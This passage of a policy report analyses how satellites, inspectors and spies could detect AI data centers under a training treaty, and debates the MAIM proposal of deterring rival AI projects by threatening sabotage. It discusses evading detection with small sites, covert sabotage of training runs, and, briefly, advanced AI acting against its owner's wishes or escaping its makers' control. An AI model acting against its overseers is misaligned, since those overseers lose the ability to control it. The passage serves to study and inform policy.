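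How easily a data center can be found depends on the type of chip as well as the number. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger, which uses Huawei's chips, draws 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, 10,000 H100-equivalents would take about 21 megawatts, compared with about 8 for the newer American chips at Colossus 2. By forcing Chinese developers to use less efficient chips, American export controls have probably made their data centers easier to detect, except for any that run on smuggled Nvidia chips. This effect will shrink as Huawei's chips become more efficient. With each new generation of chips, more computing can fit under a 10-megawatt detection limit.

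### What a site below the limit could train

Whether a 10-megawatt limit is good enough depends on how much computation a treaty bans. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip and 40 percent use, 10,000 H100s would perform this much computation in a day:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP

The table gives the time that clusters of different sizes would need to reach three of the proposed limits.

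| H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |

Sixteen chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years instead of five if they ran at full speed the whole time. As far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. An H100 processes these about twice as fast, so using them would roughly halve all the times in the table.

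Satellites could therefore do much to enforce a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, since a single site too small for them to detect would need at least four years to break it. They would help little with a ban at 10²⁴, which the same site could break in a few days. At 10²⁵, inspectors would have a few weeks to find the site, and they might not be able to see it.

Several small sites could also work together. Eight clusters of 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about a year if they could split the work without any loss of efficiency. Scher and Thiergart warn that even sites with around 5,000 chips might take part in a large run. Developers currently have strong reasons to build larger sites, and the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A ban on large training runs would give anyone who meant to cheat a reason to build smaller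 ones.

Spreading data centers out for protection against attack is a different matter. If the UAE divided its planned five gigawatts among 50 sites to limit the damage from drones, each would still have:

5,000 megawatts ÷ 50 = 100 megawatts

That is ten times Clymer's limit. The country would need more than 500 sites to get each one below 10 megawatts, and each would need its own chips, staff and power supply. A government can therefore make its data centers much harder to destroy without making them hard to find.

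### What inspectors, whistleblowers and spies add

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored sites within the rules, making sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They argue that finding hidden chips fails first as the permitted amount of computing falls. But if governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement began, because no more could go missing afterwards. Scher and Thiergart also recommend tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centers.

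Inspectors could compare the number of chips at declared sites with chipmakers' sales records. This would give a far more accurate count of missing chips than Epoch AI's estimates can, but it would not show where the chips were. There are also too few inspectors to search building by building. Under the draft treaty's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year, they would need 50 years to visit a thousand suspicious buildings in one country.

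Whistleblowers can supply an address, and the size of a building doesn't limit what they know. The size of the staff does affect the odds that somebody talks. Suppose that each person who knows about a secret site has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report is then:

- with 200 people, 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent
- with 20 people, 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 percent

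The real chances could be much lower if the government chose loyal people. Baker and colleagues also suggest using interviews to find hidden sites, but whether these work depends on how well accomplices can lie.

Intelligence agencies can recruit sources and intercept messages without the other country's consent. As with subsea cables, eavesdropping on a site's outside connections would reveal little about training. Agencies can also use sensors that pick up the vibration of fans and compressors, which might help with underground sites. These sensors have to be close to the site, so agencies can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a country. An agency may also be unwilling to reveal how it learned of a site, which makes it harder to persuade other governments that an inspection is justified. Baker and colleagues say one of the main weaknesses of such evidence is that third parties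 have difficulty checking it.

### Why seeing a building doesn't reveal what it computes

A government with no hidden data centers could still break a training limit at a site listed in every public database. Baker and colleagues therefore treat finding hidden sites and monitoring known ones as separate tasks, and count satellite images only as a supplement to their six layers of checks.

Satellite images leave even the amount of computing power uncertain. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the campus has computing power equal to 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The images showed how much heat the buildings could release but not which chips were inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred the chips from what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They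 left out a northern group of buildings that look nearly identical to the others but have far fewer cooling towers, because those buildings probably don't contain powerful AI chips.

Finding out who is using a data center is harder still. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in Memphis, which SpaceXAI owns, but a change of tenant may not change anything a satellite can see. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they have available, so Epoch AI's researchers often have to estimate a developer's computing capacity from its spending or power supply.

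Thermal images can help show that a site is running, but not whether it is training a model or answering users' questions (inference). A meter inside the building might give some indication, since the two kinds of work use power differently. Scher and Thiergart think the two would be difficult to distinguish by power use alone if a government were trying to mislead inspectors. They suggest letting inspectors see the code temporarily, so that they could record how much power known training and inference jobs use and compare later readings with those records.

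## Deterrence by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects

A government that fears a rival's AI project but has no right to inspect it can still threaten to sabotage it. In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed a system of deterrence based on such threats, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would survive to retaliate.

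The idea of bombing data centers predates MAIM. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a 2023 *Time* article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international halt to frontier AI and said that participating countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. MAIM, by contrast, can start without a treaty because each power would enforce limits on its rivals by itself.

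### The argument, premise by premise

The first premise is that a large lead in AI threatens everyone else. A country that alone had superintelligence could invent weapons faster than its rivals and might find a way to disable their nuclear forces. Rivals could not rely on its promise to use this power peacefully, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the plan's critics, expect such a lead to come from an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research without people, each generation designing the next. During a recursion, a small lead could quickly grow too large to close.

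The second premise is that frontier projects are easy to disrupt. They need billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the chips come from a few suppliers.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang infer that powerful states will threaten to sabotage any project that seems likely to give a rival dominance, and will carry out the threat if they must. A government that expects others to wreck its project before it is finished has little to gain from racing, so it holds back. Progress would then be slower, with each power watching the others.

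In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney found it unclear whether deterrence by sabotage was a forecast or a recommendation. Delaney later explained in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that it is both. The forecast is that states will behave this way anyway, and the recommendation is that they make the standoff as stable as they can, because the alternatives are worse.

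The threats escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with covert sabotage gives the rival a chance to stop before anyone gets killed. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) suggests an even milder method, in which a hostile state stirs up existing local opposition to data centers and the power and water projects they need.

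Several measures are supposed to keep the standoff stable. Governments would tell one another which activities they would not tolerate, and keep discussing this as the technology changed. They would build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals suspected them of preparing a bid for dominance. They would also accept inspections and location checks on chips, which would help rivals tell a dangerous project from a data center that only runs consumer services.

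### What the threat needs in order to work

For deterrence to work, the threatening state has to see the project in time, and both sides must know roughly what would provoke an attack. The attack has to cause a lasting delay. A rival that complies must also be able to trust that others will leave its data centers alone. MIRI's checklist of seven conditions also includes the will to carry out the threat, losses that outweigh the gain from racing, and leaders who respond to the prospect of losses.

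In the 1960s, the economist Thomas Schelling explained why a threat must include a promise of safety for those who comply. A gunman who says "one more step and I shoot" is also promising not to shoot if the other person stops. Without that promise, the other person might as well keep walking. Similarly, a state that expected sabotage even if it slowed its AI research would have no reason to slow down.

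Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised a related objection in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Hendrycks and Khoja quote its argument that halting a program would hurt a country about as much as an attack on it, because the country loses the program either way, so it may as well race and hope for the best. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can target especially risky methods, above all a recursion. A country that gave up only those methods could keep its data centers and continue using AI for most other purposes, so compliance would do it much less harm than an attack.

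The gain from racing also affects how reliable the sabotage has to be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe the reasoning of people who favor racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In their example, racing alone is worth 4 to a country, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2, and holding back while the other races 0. They attach meaning only to the order of these numbers, but the numbers can illustrate the problem. Suppose that sabotage stops a lone racer with probability *q* and leaves it with 0. Racing alone is then worse than mutual restraint if:

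4 × (1 − *q*) < 3, which means *q* > 25 percent

If racing alone were worth 100 instead of 4, *q* would have to exceed 97 percent. So the more strongly a government believes the first premise, that superintelligence brings dominance, the more reliable the sabotage must be to deter it from racing.

### When an attack would pay

The threatening state has its own calculation to make. An attack is worth its cost if:

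*p* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the attack stops the project, *L* is the loss the attacker fears if the project succeeds, and *C* is what the attacker would lose by attacking, including losses from retaliation. The numbers in the table are invented and only show how the result changes.

| Target and method | *p* | *L* | *C* | *p* × *L* | Does the attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
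| One large campus, missiles | 0.6 | 100 | 30 | 60 | Yes |
| Twenty dispersed sites, missiles | 0.2 | 100 | 30 | 20 | No |
| Twenty dispersed sites, covert sabotage | 0.1 | 100 | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| One large campus, missiles, attacker only 40 percent sure of the danger | 0.6 | 40 | 30 | 24 | No |

With *L* at 100 and *C* at 30, a missile strike is worthwhile only if it has more than a 30 percent chance of stopping the project. Spreading the chips over many sites can lower the chance below that threshold and so remove the temptation to bomb them. A rival may still be tempted to sabotage them secretly, because a state that expects to avoid blame will accept a much smaller chance of success. Doubt about whether the project is dangerous also protects it, although an attacker that overestimates *L* could strike a harmless project.

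The same inequality makes the threat believable and the attack tempting. The rival can ignore the threat if the state making it would not be better off attacking, but if that state would be better off, the rival has to worry that the attack will come even after complying.

### Whether a rival would see the danger in time

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China could observe each other's progress well enough. Arnold argues that chips, computing power and data centers are the easiest things to watch but may be poor guides to progress, because better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data could matter as much. Arnold cites DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, which surprised American officials because the company had needed far less infrastructure than its American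 competitors.

Progress could also come too fast for spies to report, and from any of a dozen or more companies, each with several sites. Spying itself adds to the tension, because an agency that learns how far a rival has got may also learn how to catch up. Arnold describes two errors that could follow. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a breakthrough in model design and do nothing.

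Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes war more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that their transparency measures would improve visibility. This is a good defense of inspections but a weaker one of the threats, because a government that is mistaken about a rival's data center does far more harm if its policy is to attack than if its policy is to wait.

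MIRI also argues that the plan is circular. Its proponents expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but without inspections a state can't tell whether a rival has done what would trigger the sabotage. The only solution MIRI sees is to threaten something other than the dangerous project, such as ordinary data centers or targets unrelated to AI. That would amount to blackmail, and states would have good reason to resist it.

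### The dispute over red lines

Hendrycks and Khoja's clearest red line is an intelligence recursion. MIRI objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. Developers could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. AI systems already help with AI research, and their share of the work can grow a little with each model. A developer can get closer to the line even without aiming to automate research, because a model that is better at programming in general will also be better at programming AI. Developers often add abilities after the main training run, so even a thorough test of a new model can miss what it will later be able to do.

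MIRI also thinks a recursion might be over before a rival could identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence.

Their other reply is that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how devastating the attack would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives a similar example from Europe. Russia does not know exactly what one of its jets or drones would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never shoot.

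These examples show that vague threats can work, but a blackout or an aircraft crossing a border happens on a particular day, and people would recognize it at once. Automated research may advance without any such event, and each small step would look much like the one before, which no rival had punished.

MIRI would prefer earlier red lines that outsiders can see, such as building advanced chip factories or concentrating chips in large data centers. MAIM would then resemble the proposed limits on training runs, with sabotage replacing inspectors. Many existing data centers would already cross these lines, so the threat would have to force their owners to undo something, which is usually harder than persuading them not to start.

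### How long sabotage would delay a project

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a determined rival down. Developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier saved version of the model if someone interferes. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. An attack on AI chips would have to work on different kinds of hardware with different owners, who could protect much of it just by turning off the power.

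The growth of computing capacity supports this view. In the Gulf example, a developer that lost half its chips recovered in about five months. With the same formula and 2.6-fold annual growth, one that lost all of them would recover in:

ln 2 ÷ ln 2.6 ≈ 0.73 years, or about 9 months

This assumes that new chips keep arriving as planned and that the developer has buildings and power for them. An attack that also destroyed large transformers could extend the delay to two years or more. China could cause an even longer delay by stopping Taiwan's chip factories, but that would risk the war that the silicon shield is supposed to prevent.

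An attacker would have to destroy about 61 percent of a whole country's AI computing capacity to set it back by six months. The United States has roughly 72 percent of the world's capacity, so this would mean destroying about 44 percent of the world total, nearly as much as all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database hold. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says the threat is not credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

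An attacker might need to hit only one company's project, which could depend on a few campuses. But a government that considered the project vital could then move it to other companies' chips, as long as a copy of the model survived. Another advantage of covert sabotage is that it could undermine trust in a model. Delaney points out that if China could plausibly claim to have hidden malicious code in an American model, the US military might not trust the model for sensitive work.

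Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a rival would have to spend money and effort protecting itself from sabotage, which would slow its research, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They do not claim that sabotage would stop every project permanently. A nine-month delay could also cancel a small lead, and in April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind. However, a small lead gives the country that is behind less reason to take the risk of sabotaging its rival. Sabotage would matter most if a recursion was turning a lead of a few months into a decisive advantage, but the attacker would then have the least time to act.

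### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find that AI sabotage lacks most of them. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, visible and traceable to the country that ordered it. The victim's own weapons would very likely survive and reach their targets. Nuclear weapons don't act by themselves, and both sides understand the situation. AI progress, by contrast, is gradual and partly hidden. A cyberattack may be untraceable, and sabotage may fail. An advanced AI might act against its owner's wishes, and governments have not yet accepted that a training run could lead to war.

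Mazarr's more basic objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Nuclear peace held because neither side could win by striking first, whereas MAIM keeps both sides constantly prepared to strike first. The RAND commentary of March 2025 warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror," with each side studying the other's AI projects almost to the point of paranoia. A country that built superintelligence before anyone attacked might also be able to block an attack, which would give countries a reason to hurry.

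Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics judge a preventive system by the standards of a retaliatory one. MAIM does not need weapons that survive a first strike, because the sabotage comes before the rival has its decisive advantage. It does not need clear attribution either, since a developer that fears disruption may hold back without knowing who would be responsible. They also point out that MAD lasted even though its assumptions were never fully met, and that MAIM would have to last only until states could replace it with something easier to verify.

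The reply answers several of the seven points but not Mazarr's objection. Under MAIM, a country could be attacked because of what a rival believed about its research, whereas a country that did nothing was fairly safe under MAD. The point about attribution also fits poorly with the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja want early, mild sabotage to serve as a warning that the rival has crossed a line, but the rival won't understand the warning if it blames a software fault or the wrong country.

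Fear of escalation could also stop the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same threat as proof that vague deterrents work. If that threat has protected the power grid, it might also protect American data centers, preventing the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

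Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. But Iran retaliated against Amazon's data centers and other targets when the United States and Israel bombed it in 2026, and China, which unlike Iran has nuclear weapons, could retaliate far more forcefully.

Delaney has put rough numbers on the forecast, assuming that the United States leads and China does the sabotaging. The estimate has three parts:

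- a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence
- if so, a 60 percent chance that China would carry out sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months
- if so, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 percent

These are one researcher's judgments, and the result is sensitive to them. If each were ten points lower, the answer would be 15 percent, and if each were ten points higher, 39 percent. Mazarr would presumably choose a lower figure for the first. Mazarr writes that most reports suggest Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and think the spread of AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, so that no single moment would give either country complete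 control. A government that shared this view would have little reason to bomb a rival's AI projects.

### Games and formal models

Tabletop exercises offer some evidence of how people make these choices. In those that Abecassis had seen by April 2025, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missiles halted AI development, but acknowledged that the sample was small. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game about the AI race in which teams playing governments that were falling behind sometimes used military force to keep the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. The game's designers said concern about this had been growing. Players risk nothing by escalating, so these results are better evidence of what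 leaders might consider than of what they would do.

Mathematical models can show which assumptions lead to sabotage. Most of them concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that roughly matches human abilities. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. That is much worse than the result Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope for, in which the threat of sabotage is enough to deter rivals. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes the situation less stable, even though repetition often helps players cooperate in simpler games. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes shared dangers,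 such as misuse or AI that does not do what its makers intend.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to compare the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage if it fails, and *I* the cost of mounting it. A first strike is worthwhile only if the value of winning exceeds:

*V** = (*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) ÷ π

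With invented values of 1,000 for *D* and 10 for *I*, the threshold is about 120 if the strike has a 90 percent chance of success and 9,100 if the chance is 10 percent. Weapons that can survive an attack therefore make waiting the better choice. In the paper's AGI race, a country that waits has no such protection. If the leader succeeds, it dominates everyone else and nobody can retaliate. If the leader loses control of its AI, the country that waited suffers the disaster too. A larger disaster therefore does much less to discourage racing than a larger nuclear war does to discourage a first strike.

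This result is compatible with Root's. Shared dangers give two countries a reason to stop together, but a country that stops alone remains exposed to what the other builds. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues more hopefully that self-interest could lead states to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. Its model allows for a "safe loss," in which the rival wins but the loser comes to no harm. Leaders' estimates of how likely a safe loss is should strongly affect their choices, since a country that expects to survive losing has much less reason to race or attack.

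In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with RAND, Sarah Kreps considers the ambiguous period before AGI the most likely source of miscalculation. Kreps argues, unusually, that faster development could improve stability by shortening this period. Faster development would help if the main danger is that governments misjudge one another, but would make matters worse if it is that developers lose control of what they build.

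### Whether to protect data centers or leave them exposed

A government that buries its data centers, disperses them or improves their security lowers the chance that an attack would succeed. In the invented example, *p* falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and a missile strike is no longer worthwhile. The rival is then less tempted to strike in a crisis. But the protected government also has less to fear if it races, which is why Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want projects to stay vulnerable.

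Nuclear powers have stayed vulnerable on purpose before. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses, partly because a country that could block retaliation might be more willing to strike first. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew. Each side could check compliance by counting the other's defensive missiles and radars, but a rival would find it hard to confirm that an AI company had left its computer security weak.

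Barnett and Scher observe that security under a sabotage regime would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing a model, yet weak enough for foreign governments to monitor and disrupt the project (*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, 2025). It is doubtful that any company could reliably meet both conditions, since criminals can buy or copy some of the tools that governments use. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under such a regime as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium. They rate both risks as low under an international halt, which they favor.

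A project secured only against cyberattacks might be in more danger from missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that physical attack would then be the only threat left and that deterrence based on it would be unstable. Delaney lists a related argument against pursuing the highest level of computer security, that rivals have less reason to bomb a project if they can still see into it and interfere with it electronically.

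Remote sites involve a similar trade-off. If an attack would kill few people, the attacker can expect milder retaliation, so *C* falls, which makes the threat more believable but also makes the attack more tempting. A remote location also does little to protect civilians who depend on the data center from far away, as Yandex's customers found when Ukraine hit the company's sites.

Mazarr takes the opposite position from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. He wants the United States to hide, disperse, harden and defend its AI infrastructure, keep up with China in AI, and strengthen the rest of society against AI-related dangers such as cyberattacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends resilience instead of trying to win the race or slow it. Both proposals would make an attack less attractive, but neither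 would do much to stop a country from building a dangerous AI behind its defenses. This limitation matters less to Mazarr, who expects AI progress to be gradual.

The most dangerous time could be while a country is still hardening its AI sites. If its projects are exposed today but will be well protected in two years, a rival that thinks an attack would succeed now and fail later has a reason to strike before the work is finished. Concealment adds to this danger because the rival can't tell whether the new bunkers are for defense or for a secret race. A government could reduce the risk by explaining its plans and accepting more inspection while it hardens its sites. The UAE's plan to put some data centers inside mountains is less provocative because nobody expects the UAE to use them to dominate the world.

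### Proposed limits on attacking data centers

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally pledge not to preempt each other's progress in AI. The United States would make this pledge official doctrine and disclose some information about its forces and plans. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem, but thinks such promises could lead to further steps, such as working together to stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that restraint is in the United States' own interest. A preventive war against an equal or nearly equal power would do great harm to the United States, so it may be worth giving up the ability to overpower its adversaries if that lowers the risk of such a war.

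An unconditional pledge would conflict with MAIM because it gives up the threat that is supposed to prevent racing. A conditional pledge could avoid this conflict. Each country could promise not to attack data centers that the other had declared and opened to inspection, while making no promise about secret ones. Complying would make owners safer, as Schelling's argument requires, and concealment would become riskier. But inspectors still lack reliable ways to check what a declared site is computing.

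In a comparable agreement, India and Pakistan promised in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992. Lists of data centers would also be useful to an attacker, but satellites have already made most large ones easy to locate, so a country would give away little by sharing them.

A weaker rule already covers some cyberattacks. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts that included Americans, Chinese and Russians agreed that states should not violate international law by using cyberattacks to damage critical infrastructure. The rule is voluntary. Each country decides which of its infrastructure is critical, so the United States and China could each designate their frontier data centers. The rule doesn't cover missiles or drones, and the strikes by Russia and Ukraine suggest that countries already at war would need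 something stronger.

A ban on covert sabotage would be difficult to enforce because large training runs are often interrupted by ordinary faults. While training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. A saboteur could disguise an attack as an ordinary failure, and a government could mistake ordinary failures for an attack. The two countries would need a quick way to ask each other about suspicious failures, similar to the hotline Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

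American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, their governments agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons, but the agreement does not address military action against AI. A pledge not to attack or sabotage declared data centers would be a natural subject for future talks, and it would restrict both governments less than a limit on AI training.
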